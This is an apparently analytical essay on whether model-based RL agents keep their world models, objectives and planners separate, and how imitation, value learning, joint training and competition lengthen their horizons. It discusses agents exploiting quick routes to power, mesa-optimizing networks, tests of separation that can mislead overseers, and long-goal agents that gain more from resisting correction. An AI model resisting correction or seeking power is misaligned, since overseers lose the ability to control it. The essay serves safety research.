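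Millidge's argument has some force for a pure copy of a short-horizon planner. A planner will exploit a quick way to gain power as soon as its world model predicts one, while a copy that does no search has no obvious way to discover it. But the copy also can't simulate actions and reject the dangerous ones, so it may walk off a ledge the planner would have avoided.

### How repeated planning lengthens the horizon

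Developers usually train the agent to imitate the planner over more than one round, using what the agent learned in each round to improve the planner for the next. If the agent learns values as well as actions, each round can extend its objective further into the future.

Let $V_0$ be zero for every state. Each round plans $H$ steps and adds the value learned in the round before:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \left( r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^H V_k(s_H) \right).$$

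In the first round, the added value is zero, so $V_1(s)$ is the most the agent can earn in $H$ steps. In the second, the planner simulates $H$ steps and adds $V_1(s_H)$, the most the agent can earn in the next $H$ steps, so $V_2(s)$ is the best total over $2H$ steps. By the same reasoning, the planner in round $k$ optimizes over $kH$ steps. With $H = 5$, the planner in round 20 optimizes over 100 steps while simulating only five.

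This calculation assumes a predictable environment, an exact search and exact values. Errors would make the growth less regular, but they wouldn't keep the objective limited to $H$ steps.

One extra round is enough for the work-or-build agent with a three-step planner and no discounting. After the first round, the agent has learned that three steps are worth 3 without the tool and 6 with it.

| Plan | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
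|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Build at once, then work | 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

The planner works in round 1 and builds in round 2, just as a six-step planner would.

Pure imitation doesn't have this effect. Suppose each round only copies the planner's actions and uses the copy to start the next search. The search begins with "work, work, work", which scores 3, and finds nothing better within three steps, so every later copy also learns to work. A better starting point can help the planner find a plan it would have missed, but it doesn't change which plan scores highest.

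The planner can choose to invest even if the agent never learns the value of the best possible behaviour. Suppose a critic learns what the always-working copy would earn over ten steps, which is 10 without the tool and 20 with it. A three-step planner that adds these estimates scores 3 + 10 = 13 for working and 2 + 20 = 22 for building. It therefore builds the tool, provided that training included some states in which the short-sighted copy had it.

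### From AlphaZero to robot control

DeepMind's AlphaZero made this kind of loop famous. It learned Go, chess and shogi by searching with a policy and a value network, training the policy to imitate the search, and searching again with the improved networks. As in MuZero's board games, the objective covered the whole game from the first round, so training didn't have to extend its horizon a few moves at a time.

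Byravan and colleagues tried a similar approach on simulated robots in 2021. A planner that looked ten steps ahead chose about half the actions during training. When they trained the policy on this data with a standard model-free method, the agent did well with the planner's help, but on the hardest tasks the policy alone did no better than one trained without a planner. After they added an imitation term, the policy matched the planner without searching.

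This success is weaker evidence for pure imitation than it seems, because the training still included the model-free term, which favoured actions with high long-run value according to a learned critic. The policy could therefore learn from rewards beyond the planner's ten steps.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict the move evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search. The network reached grandmaster strength in online blitz games without searching during play. Stockfish's evaluations estimate who will win, so the network learned an objective that extends to the end of the game.

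The imitation loop has since become more effective for robot control. TD-MPC2 already has a policy that suggests plans and a critic that estimates how much reward the policy will collect. On difficult tasks, such as making a simulated dog run, the policy is much worse than the planner, so the critic estimates the reward of a weaker agent than the one that acts.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* by training the policy to imitate the planner. The policy became nearly as good as the planner on a standard set of simulated bodies. On the seven hardest tasks, the agent needed 90,000 steps of experience on average to reach a high score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Replanning frequently to produce fresh examples would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers updated only a few stored examples at a time. This required less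 than a hundredth of the replanning that similar methods use.

In tests on two of the hardest tasks, using the copied policy only to guide the search brought no improvement. Performance improved when the critic learned the value of the copied policy. TD-MPC2's critic already estimated long-term value, so this result doesn't show that the objective's horizon got longer. But it suggests that a developer who began with pure imitation would have a good reason to add value learning, which would start to lengthen that horizon.

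Their critic learns from one simulated reward plus its own value estimate for the next state. This resembles the recursion above with $H = 1$, except that it uses the policy's action instead of the best one. Each round of updates can carry information about later rewards back one more step, until discounting makes it negligible.

### Planning only in unfamiliar states

An agent can switch between the planner and a policy trained to imitate it. Fast-TD-MPC, by Goh and colleagues, uses the imitation policy most of the time and calls TD-MPC2's full planner when a state looks unusual. It decides by measuring how far the current latent state is from the states the policy normally visits, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

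The table shows results on DMControl, a collection of simulated bodies and control tasks. The disturbed trials combined sensor noise, faulty actions, sudden pushes and changes in gravity. The mixed controller used a threshold that 90% of familiar states would fall below.

| Controller | Normal return | Normal time per step | Disturbed return | Disturbed time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at every step | 820 | 27.3 ms | 616 | 27.2 ms |
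| Copied policy alone | 623 | 1.6 ms | 405 | 1.7 ms |
| Policy with planner as backup | 785 | 6.5 ms | 586 | 13.6 ms |

The backup planner handled 18% of steps in normal trials and 45% in disturbed ones, which accounts for the longer times. Choosing when to plan helped here, since an agent that planned at every fifth step took about as long in normal trials but scored only 743.

Results on other task collections were uneven. On Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, the copied policy succeeded in 87% of trials and the planner in 84%, so there was little need for a backup. On ManiSkill2, the planner succeeded in 65% of trials, the copied policy in 19% and the mixture in 32%. All the tests were in simulation.

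The planner that Fast-TD-MPC copies includes a learned terminal value, so the policy learns to make choices that serve a long-horizon objective. If an engineer later removed the terminal value from the backup planner, the old policy would still make about four in five decisions in normal conditions at the threshold in the table. Those decisions would continue to serve the long-horizon objective until someone retrained the policy.

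Adding a guardrail cost to the planner would have the same limited effect, because the gate calls the planner only in unfamiliar states, and familiar states can also be dangerous. A kitchen robot may pass a hot stove every day without ever triggering the planner that would steer it away.

### Training backwards from a deadline

*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) presents an alternative to value learning for extending the objective. The method builds a far-sighted policy without a learned critic. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of decisions and starts from a policy that has already practised in a simulated version of the task.

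It then improves the decisions in reverse order. For the last decision, it samples many possible states, adjusts the action in each to reduce the predicted cost, and trains a policy to reproduce the adjusted actions. It then does the same for the preceding decision, except that each simulation continues to the end of the task using the later policy it has just corrected. It repeats this until it reaches the first decision.

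In a steering task with 16 decisions and a hidden wind, the finished policies had a cost 0.13% higher than the best planner's in one version and 0.53% higher in another. The policies took 5 to 6 microseconds per action, while the planner took nearly two seconds, although the timings come from different hardware. The gap was larger on a simulated robot arm, where the planner's cost was 5.8% lower than the policy's.

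Each step backwards adds one decision to the objective, so it grows from only the final decision and its result for the last policy to all 16 decisions for the first. The corrected later policies replace $V_k$, because simulating them to the end shows what a state leads to. An engineer who inspected this agent would find no critic and no search, even though its first action would depend on the outcome 16 steps later. But the objective can't extend past the final date, so the designer can limit it by choosing an earlier one.

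Huh also shows that what a network would learn by imitation depends on the choice of planner. In a docking task, a craft can use extra power on its sensors to measure its position more clearly. Planners that optimized a fixed sequence of actions never did this, because a fixed sequence can't respond to sensor readings. These planners docked successfully in 36% of trials, compared with 83% for Huh's policies. A network that imitated one of them would also learn not to use the extra power.

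### A short planner on top of a long-horizon policy

The robot controller of Layeghi and colleagues, published in July 2026, runs a planner at every step but uses it only to correct a far-sighted policy. The robot's action is the sum

$$u_t = \pi(o_t) + r_t,$$

where $\pi(o_t)$ is the policy's proposal for the current observation and $r_t$ is the correction. The planner pays a penalty for large corrections, which keeps the robot close to the proposal.

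The optimizer that produced the training examples planned 150 to 200 steps ahead, or up to two seconds of movement. In the settings listed for the finished controllers, the planner looks only four to six steps ahead, or 40 to 60 milliseconds. When a robot arm had to push a box, a short-horizon planner almost never succeeded without the policy at any horizon tested, but it often succeeded with the policy.

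The other two tasks show how the short and long objectives can conflict. A four-legged robot meant to move forward could keep its short-term cost low by standing nearly still, which avoided penalties for tilting. In a task where a robotic finger had to turn an object, the policy alone sometimes did better than the policy combined with planning over the shortest horizons, because the planner's corrections disturbed movements that would have helped later.

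Even at a horizon of zero, when the planner makes no corrections, the policy acts on what it learned from the long plans.

### Training choices that keep the horizon short

A policy trained to imitate the planner keeps the planner's $H$-step limit on the objective if everything it learns from depends only on the next $H$ steps. An $H$-step planner with no terminal value can provide such training examples, including for states the policy reaches by mistake. The policy can then replace the planner or initialize the planner's search without extending the objective beyond $H$ steps.

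Selecting the examples by their outcome breaks this rule. Layeghi and colleagues trained only on plans that completed the task, which made sense for a controller meant to be far-sighted. With a short-horizon planner, the same filter would add information about the whole task to the training data. If an imperfect three-step planner sometimes built the tool by accident, and a developer kept only the highest-earning episodes, the copy would learn to build it.

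A policy that imitates people picks up whatever long-range purposes they had. A policy trained directly on an objective, without a planner to copy, takes on that objective's horizon. *LePlanner* (2026), for example, trains a controller inside a frozen world model to reach a goal and stay there, so the period over which training scores the controller determines how far-sighted it becomes.

A designer can keep value learning bounded by limiting the number of rounds. If the values start at zero, four rounds with a five-step planner give a 20-step objective. But resuming training from the saved values extends the objective beyond 20 steps, and installing them in a new agent carries over the longer objective. Resetting the values to zero before each round would keep the objective at five steps, but it would also lose the improvement that the rounds were meant to bring.

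A planner's short horizon can also fail to limit its behavior when its search starts from a far-sighted policy's plan. This is most likely when the short-horizon objective gives every plan the same score, as it did for the cart whose cost was 1 everywhere except at the target. The search then has no basis for changing the initial plan, so the policy determines the action.

Developers can't tell from the weights which of these methods produced them, so they would need to keep a record of the training and test the finished policy. The most informative tests use states in which a short-horizon planner and a long-horizon planner would choose different actions. A policy that builds the tool when a three-step planner would work instead has probably learned from something beyond the third step. Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because the policy may behave differently in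 untested states.

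## Whether the separation survives end-to-end training

A policy that imitates a planner can optimize over a long horizon even if nothing in its code shows this. The same can happen in the planner's own modules if developers train them together. *End-to-end training* measures an error at the system's output, calculates how much each parameter in every module contributed to it, and adjusts them all. If the error depends on the task, the world model can learn part of the objective even though the design diagram still shows them as separate.

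### Three tests of separation

In a *forecast test*, researchers train the system twice on the same recordings with different objectives, then give both world models the same states and actions. If model and objective are separate, the forecasts match, apart from chance differences between training runs. Both versions of the work-or-build agent should predict that the tool takes two steps to build, however much reward the agent gets for working.

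A *swap test* keeps the world model and installs a new objective. The agent's behaviour should follow the new objective without further training.

A *removal test* sets the terminal value to zero and checks whether the agent still accounts for consequences beyond the steps its planner simulates. A three-step planner that builds the tool because of its terminal value should then go back to working. If it keeps building the tool, some other part of the agent holds the long-range information.

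Researchers have run parts of these tests, usually to answer other questions. In a clean swap test, Sobal and colleagues flipped the sign of the cost, and their agent moved away from its former goal. Their world model had finished training before anyone chose a task, so it would also pass the forecast test. For agents whose modules learned together, the nearest equivalents are a transfer experiment in a small gridworld, a test of planning with a robot model but without its policy, and a test of MuZero's search without its value network.

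### Joint training on prediction alone

Training modules together doesn't necessarily mix the world model with an objective. Zhang and colleagues train all levels of H-JEPA at once, and errors at the upper levels adjust the encoders below them. But the training loss includes only each level's prediction error and a term that prevents collapse. The goal image is introduced when planning starts, so it can't have influenced how the model learned to forecast.

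An *inverse-dynamics* loss, which trains the network to infer what action led from one observation to the next, was added to extend the method to varied videos of real robots. This encourages the model to keep details that the robot's actions affect, but it doesn't favour any outcome, because the movement that closes a drawer, for example, is the same whatever the reason for closing it.

The architecture in LeCun's 2022 paper allows a closer connection between the world model and the objective, because gradients of the cost can adjust the world model during training as well as the actions during planning. If the world model predicts that a plan will leave a cup 4 centimetres from its target, a planner can lower the cost by changing the actions. A training algorithm that can adjust the world model can also lower the cost by changing the prediction, so that the same actions seem to put the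 cup on the target.

Planners avoid this by holding the model's parameters fixed while they search. During training, the prediction error pushes the forecast back toward the truth, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how heavily the designer weights that error against the cost. Some systems have no prediction error for the next state.

### Models that need only get the value right

A *value-equivalent* model has to predict how good the future will be but not what it will look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the definition. Choose a set of policies $\pi$ and a set of value functions $V$. For each pair and each state $s$, calculate

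$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr),$$

the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if its transition probabilities always give the same answer as the real ones.

Suppose a corridor leads to a red room half the time and a blue room otherwise, and each room is worth 5. A model that always predicts the red room still gives the corridor the correct value of 5. If a new objective makes the blue room worth 10 and the red room worth nothing, the corridor is still worth 5, but the model now gives it a value of 0 and so fails the swap test.

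MuZero learns a model of this kind. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes its loss as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left(\ell_{\text{policy}}^k + \ell_{\text{value}}^k + \ell_{\text{reward}}^k\right),$$

where $k$ counts simulated steps. The three terms compare the predicted action probabilities, value and reward with their targets. No term compares the predicted state with the state that really followed. In Go, where the value target is the final result, a long-horizon objective therefore shapes every step the model learns to simulate.

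In theory, this could still produce a model that evaluates many policies correctly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on the model's error in long-run value. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses of this family, as researchers normally use them, don't always lead to the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections.

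### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

A new objective usually requires a new policy, so a reusable model must evaluate behaviour unlike what it learned from. *What model does MuZero learn?* measured how well MuZero's model does this on two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents per task and compared each model's predicted rewards with those from the true environment.

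Predictions for the agent's own policy were nearly exact over short sequences but got worse as they approached the five or ten steps used in training. The errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agent learned later, and more search can't find a better strategy if the model doesn't rate it as better.

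The researchers then tried to measure what the model itself contributed to planning. They replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, cut off after 16 to 128 steps depending on the task. In some runs, they also removed the learned policy that normally suggests moves. Without that policy, planning partly worked on the pole task, but much less well than with the true dynamics, and it failed completely on the other two tasks.

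With the policy restored, planning outperformed the policy alone in the control tasks but not in Breakout. The policy steered the search toward familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. A designer who gave MuZero a new objective would lose this benefit, because the old policy would steer the search toward actions that suited the old objective.

This experiment resembles a removal test, since the search no longer used learned long-range values. But it compared overall scores and didn't test whether the agent had stopped responding to distant outcomes. The guided search also kept a policy trained on earlier searches that used the value network, so long-range information could still influence the agent's choices.

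### Objective mismatch and optimistic models

Developers let the objective shape the model because accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good performance. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's accuracy at predicting the next step doesn't always correlate with the performance of the agent that uses it. The paper calls this problem *objective mismatch* because the model is trained to predict accurately in the hope that the agent will perform better too.

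A model might predict a robot hand's path through empty air almost perfectly but mispredict when a finger touches a ball. Its average error would be tiny, yet the robot would drop the ball. Another model could be badly wrong about places the robot never visits, and those errors would do no harm.

Lambert and colleagues proposed weighting some training examples more heavily than others. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes many later attempts to solve the mismatch and concludes that the relationship between model accuracy and performance is still poorly understood. In some studies, extra accuracy brings diminishing gains in performance, and one theoretical argument is that learning from single steps is already optimal.

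A more radical remedy is to train the model and the policy on the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, do this by training the model to produce transitions that look real and also lead to high reward. In an environment with some randomness, the best model by this standard isn't the true one. If $p(\tau)$ is the real probability of a sequence of events $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, which must be positive, the best model predicts the sequence with probability

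$$q(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}.$$

Suppose an action earns 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5. The formula gives the better outcome a probability of 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5) = 0.9, so the model predicts an average of 8.2. Such a model fails the forecast test by design. If the designer reversed the two rewards and retrained the model on the same recordings, it would give the outcome that used to earn 9 a probability of 0.1.

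Eysenbach and colleagues compensate by penalizing the policy for relying on transitions that the model makes too likely. In this one-step example, the penalty cancels the optimism exactly and brings the estimate back to 5. But on the robot tasks, they found that the penalty discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so they left it out of the policy's reward and kept the optimistic training for the model.

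The resulting models made some physically impossible predictions. In one, a puck slid toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. In another, a running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it would be in reality. The real physics in these tasks is deterministic, so an ideal version of the method would have learned it correctly. The researchers attribute the errors to the limited capacity of their networks.

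Despite the distortion, the method roughly matched a leading conventional method on three locomotion tasks and outperformed it on four manipulation tasks. Optimism can help during training by encouraging an agent to try things that would look hopeless under a realistic forecast. It is more dangerous in a deployed planner. If a robot loses reward whenever it hits someone, this kind of training favours forecasts in which people step out of the way.

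Eysenbach and colleagues also ran something close to a swap test by transferring an optimistic model to new tasks. The model had learned in a ten-by-ten grid where random noise pushed the agent equally in every direction, but it wrongly predicted that the noise would tend to push the agent toward the goal. Reusing this model didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks, and it sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original. This is mildly encouraging, but the model's errors concerned only the noise in a very small world, and the agent still had to learn each new task.

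*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the training objectives of the model and policy as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable". It argues that developers can often tolerate a model that fits only the current policy's experience if the agent has a single task, but not if the environment changes.

### LeWAM trains prediction and action together

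A recent robot system shows how much joint training can improve performance. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained an encoder, a world model and a policy together, using about 17 million parameters and no reward. One branch of the network predicts the latent state five steps ahead from the actions in between. The other branch learns to produce the ten actions that came next in the recording, given an image of the goal. The loss is

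$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + L_{\text{action}} + 0.04\,L_{\text{spread}},$$

where the last term keeps the latent states from collapsing.

During planning, the action branch proposes five moves, the prediction branch estimates where they lead, and the two alternate until the plan is long enough. The planner generates several plans this way, adjusts each to bring its predicted end closer to the goal image, and picks the best.

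Fu and colleagues compared LeWAM with LeWorldModel, which learns by prediction alone and searches from random plans. LeWAM raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact-rich tasks, where the robot must touch and move objects. With goals 100 steps away, it raised average success from 10.9% to 46.2%, and it planned 32.3 times faster. The long-horizon gain varied widely by task. Success rose from 4% to 82% for moving a cube, but only from about 1% to 3% for a button puzzle.

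The goal image goes only to the action branch, so changing the goal doesn't directly change a forecast. But both branches use the same encoder, and the action loss helps determine which information the encoder keeps. Fu and colleagues tested the effect by removing the action branch after training and planning with the prediction branch alone. They also trained linear probes to recover physical facts from the latent states. A probe score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means none.

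| Measure | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without the action branch, Push-T | 92.4% | 84.0% |
| Planning without the action branch, Cube | 63.8% | 86.0% |
| Probe for the robot's own state, Scene | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Probe for object states, Scene | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Probe for object states, Push-T | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probe for object states, Puzzle | 0.60 | 0.37 |

LeWAM's world model still works without the policy it was trained with, so the two parts remain separable to some extent. But the policy affected what the model represents. In the button puzzle, the objects' states became harder to recover with a linear probe, although LeWAM solved the task far more often than LeWorldModel did (74% against 10% with goals 25 steps away). Measuring only success would not have revealed this loss. An engineer who later wanted an objective about the buttons might find less of the necessary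 information in the model, unless the encoder had kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents a different system, also named LeWAM, whose latent space omits visual features that don't affect the task's dynamics, and describes this as an advantage for modeling actions. But a later objective may depend on those features, as in the earlier example of finding a red block.

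The planner also contributes less to LeWAM's behaviour than its design suggests. Across four tasks, the policy succeeded in 86.7% of trials on its own and in 91.5% with planning. If an engineer reversed the planner's cost function, as Sobal and colleagues did, to make the robot avoid the state in the image, the policy would still propose ways to reach that state. A penalty in the search would discourage large changes to those proposals. The result might suit neither objective, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

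A removal test would face a similar problem because LeWAM has no terminal value to remove, and its policy, like others trained on demonstrations, may have learned goals that extend beyond any simulated plan. The inverse-dynamics loss in H-JEPA avoids most of this risk because it trains the model to infer an action from its result, rather than to predict which action someone chose to reach a goal.

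Training the encoder end to end brought no clear advantage on a real robot, where the policy acted without planning. The full system succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 32 for a version with a frozen, separately trained encoder. In simulation, end-to-end training beat frozen encoders, so the benefit may depend on how much data is available.

Language-model agents can combine the parts even more closely. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a single language model to write both the states it expects a plan to produce and an estimate of the plan's chance of success. The forecast and the estimate are distinct in the text, but the same weights produce both. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on examples of such reasoning taught agents to imitate the format without predicting well, so a written forecast alone doesn't show that an agent has a reliable world model. To address this,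 the paper adds an earlier stage of training on prediction.

### What an agent has to learn from its goals

Joint training puts the separation at risk, but a designer can't simply train on a short-horizon reward and expect a good long-range model to appear. Richens and colleagues prove two theorems that help explain why. Theorem 1, the source of the error formula given near the start, shows that an agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities more accurately as the agent handles more sub-goals and comes closer to the best possible success rate.

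An agent that can handle 101 sub-goals reveals a probability of one half to within 0.1, even if its success rate is only half the best possible. The result is weaker for rare events. Even an optimal agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveals a 1% probability only to within about 2 percentage points, so it may know almost nothing about an unlikely disaster.

The proof assumes that the agent is competent at every goal in a certain set, which real agents rarely are. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which roughly halved when the agents could handle four times as many sub-goals.

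Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve on the next step. We can't use its policy to put useful bounds on any transition probability. Suppose two buttons open a door with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. An agent that must open the door on its next step presses the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so we can't infer either probability from its choice.

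An agent's choices when pursuing goals with several steps reveal how likely it thinks its actions are to work. For example, the agent might have to bet for or against a button working at least seven times in ten presses. Its choice shows whether it puts the button's reliability above or below about 0.65. Enough such choices, with different thresholds, narrow the estimate.

An agent whose objective covers only immediate results doesn't need to learn how likely events are, let alone how they unfold over months. Separate training on prediction is a more dependable way to get a long-range model.

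Theorem 2 shows that a next-step agent can do without a world model, but training may still produce one, because a network can learn more than its reward requires, especially if it was first trained to predict video or text. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives of five or ten steps. By Theorem 1, an optimal agent with up to ten sub-goals already reveals a probability of one half to within 0.24.

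The number of sub-goals also doesn't measure the objective's horizon. Many of the goals in Theorem 1 have no deadline, so a single sub-goal could take a thousand steps. If the agent observes its environment in full and the environment's rules don't change, it can also predict distant events by applying an accurate one-step model repeatedly. But people and markets depend on hidden facts that might matter only much later, and a short-term reward would give an agent little reason to learn about those facts.

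### Planning inside a reward-trained network

Reward can also produce planning in a network that has no separate planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million moves, without a world model or a search procedure.

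Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's internal activity for each square of the board. The probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if ever, and from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its internal plan became more accurate.

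To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's internal activity to favour the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials when walking, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% when pushing a box. Random alterations of similar size worked in at most about a third of trials on average.

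In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. They found 59 internal channels that store planned moves. When they erased these channels' memory at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. The connections between the planning channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. But the channels also carry positive signals along promising routes and negative signals back from obstacles, much as a value function would.

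A removal test on this network would be misleading. The network chooses moves through an output separate from its labelled value output, so deleting the value output after training would not change its moves. The evaluations that guide its plan are in the same channels that represent the route.

The network's preferences also differ slightly from its reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the planning channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes short routes because its internal search connects a box to a target sooner along them. The researchers used this to make the agent choose a longer route. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search.

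These agents learned to solve whole puzzles, so the experiments don't show that a short-horizon reward would produce long-range planning. Sokoban also suits this kind of network because its grid of activity matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another simple game and another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

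The evidence for language models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It distinguishes between plan information that a probe can read and places in the network where changing that information changes the output. Whether a model formed such places depended on its size and architecture, and a strong probe result wasn't enough to predict whether a model would form them.

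### Whether separate modules stay separate

In forum discussions, Byrnes and his critics disagree about how much protection a modular design offers. Byrnes doubts that anyone can yet write a safe intrinsic cost, but he thinks it matters that the world model and the values are in separate, labelled data structures. His critics answer that planning and values do not stay within their own modules.

Labels have a practical advantage. If one array holds forecasts and another holds evaluations, an engineer knows where to look for a prediction and where to install a new goal. The Sokoban researchers had to inspect every channel to find this out, and earlier probes had mixed the channels that drive behaviour with others that merely correlate with it. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the agent-movement channels directly, they changed the agent's move in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for a probe.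 Sobal and colleagues reversed their agent's goal without needing this kind of inspection.

The critics are right that a module may not learn to do what its designer intended and labeled it as doing. MuZero's "model" learns from values and policies, LeWAM's action loss shapes the representation its forecasts depend on, and a "policy" can contain a planner. A world model can also pick up values by learning to predict the agent's own future choices, as the upper model in He and colleagues' hierarchical planner does.

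Both positions are compatible with the evidence, since labels are useful when training keeps them accurate. A designer can help keep them accurate by training the world model on prediction first, freezing it, and blocking gradients from everything added later. Later training can't build a new objective into the frozen parameters, but a policy trained on top of them can still learn to plan.

Even when gradients are blocked, the objective still influences the world model through the data the agent collects. A work-or-build agent with a three-step objective never builds its tool, so a world model trained only on its experience has no examples of what the tool does. The designer would have to add recordings that don't depend on the agent's goals, such as videos of people and other machines, or let the agent explore for a while without pursuing its objective.

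## Whether the separation survives competition

Competition pushes developers to merge the world model, objective and planner into a single network, or at least to train them together. It also pushes them to lengthen the objective's horizon. A developer can give in to either pressure and resist the other, though arguments about AI competition often treat them as one. The systems described earlier include all four combinations.

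| | Objective ends soon | Objective reaches far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained without the objective | V-JEPA 2-AC, with subgoals from people | HWM, whose top planner picks its own subgoals |
| One network, or parts trained together on reward | The language model that MONA trained on loan applications | MuZero in board games |

Resisting the pressure to merge the world model with the objective isn't enough for safety, because an agent that keeps them separate but has a ten-year objective would still lack the protection that a short horizon is supposed to give.

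### Why competition might remove both

Customers pay for finished work, and a long job is worth more to them if nobody has to supervise it. Joint training often raises scores, as it did for LeWAM, and a trained policy acts much faster than a planner that has to search.

In the economic argument of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen expects *agent AIs*, which act by themselves, to outcompete *tool AIs*, which work out an answer and leave people to act on it. He gives two reasons. Users want outcomes, such as being at their destination, more than they want directions. Agents also learn better because they can try out their own ideas and choose which data to collect. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman only after it stopped relying on human games and played against itself.

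A robot with a three-step objective is already an agent in this sense, but the economic argument still applies to it, because someone else has to do its long-range planning. Branwen appeals to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. Suppose a robot takes 10 seconds to reach each subgoal and a person takes 30 seconds to prepare the next one. Doubling the robot's speed cuts the cycle from 40 seconds to 35, while letting the robot choose its own subgoals almost instantly cuts it to about 10. A company that automates the person's job in this way also extends the robot's objective over the whole task, as HWM does.

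Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The case for long objectives depends on a similar assumption, since Jiang and colleagues found that planners with little data did better when they discounted the future steeply. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

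In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue for longer objectives. They object that language models mostly pursue outcomes within a single short conversation, and they want agents that learn continuously for years. A health agent might follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months, and a science agent might try to discover a new material. Some of its steps could bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm in the short term, as long as they contributed to later success.

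Silver and Sutton also reject the kind of advance approval that MONA relies on, because experts may fail to appreciate a good idea. They prefer rewards measured in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results.

But they don't ask developers to merge the modules. Their agent would plan using a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including reward. Their argument is about the length of the objective and is compatible with a separate planner.

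Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer opportunities to intervene in what such agents do. Their main remedy is a reward function that adapts to users' feedback, so that people can correct a bad goal before it causes much damage. This works only if the agent doesn't resist correction, and an agent whose goal lasts for months has more time to benefit from resisting.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

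In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that competition does not require agents with open-ended goals. Customers want services such as driving, translation and engineering design, and he argues that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. In the earlier terminology, these services have fixed deadlines. An agent with a bounded task has little use for resources it could exploit only after the task ends.

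He gives cancer research as an example. A research organization could use different systems to model cells, run experiments and manage projects, instead of telling one agent to cure cancer. People would keep control of funding and clinical trials, as the law often already requires.

Drexler also gives commercial reasons for this arrangement. Developers can test a component thoroughly, reuse it elsewhere and have independent systems check one another's work. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a component trained on children in playgrounds will model that behaviour well. Drexler is happy for developers to train individual components end to end, so he accepts some merging but keeps each task bounded.

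His answer to Branwen's bottleneck is that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI system that can make them well can also offer people excellent options.

How well this answer holds depends on how fast the rest of the work becomes. If people's decisions take up 1% of a project's time, removing the people saves only 1%. But if AI does the other 99% a hundred times faster, people's decisions take up half of the time that remains, and removing them doubles the speed again. Drexler replies that a hurried manager could choose quickly from a menu of good options. But the manager might not understand the options well enough to reject a dangerous one. Branwen gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers. At first the people chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved,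 people's mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

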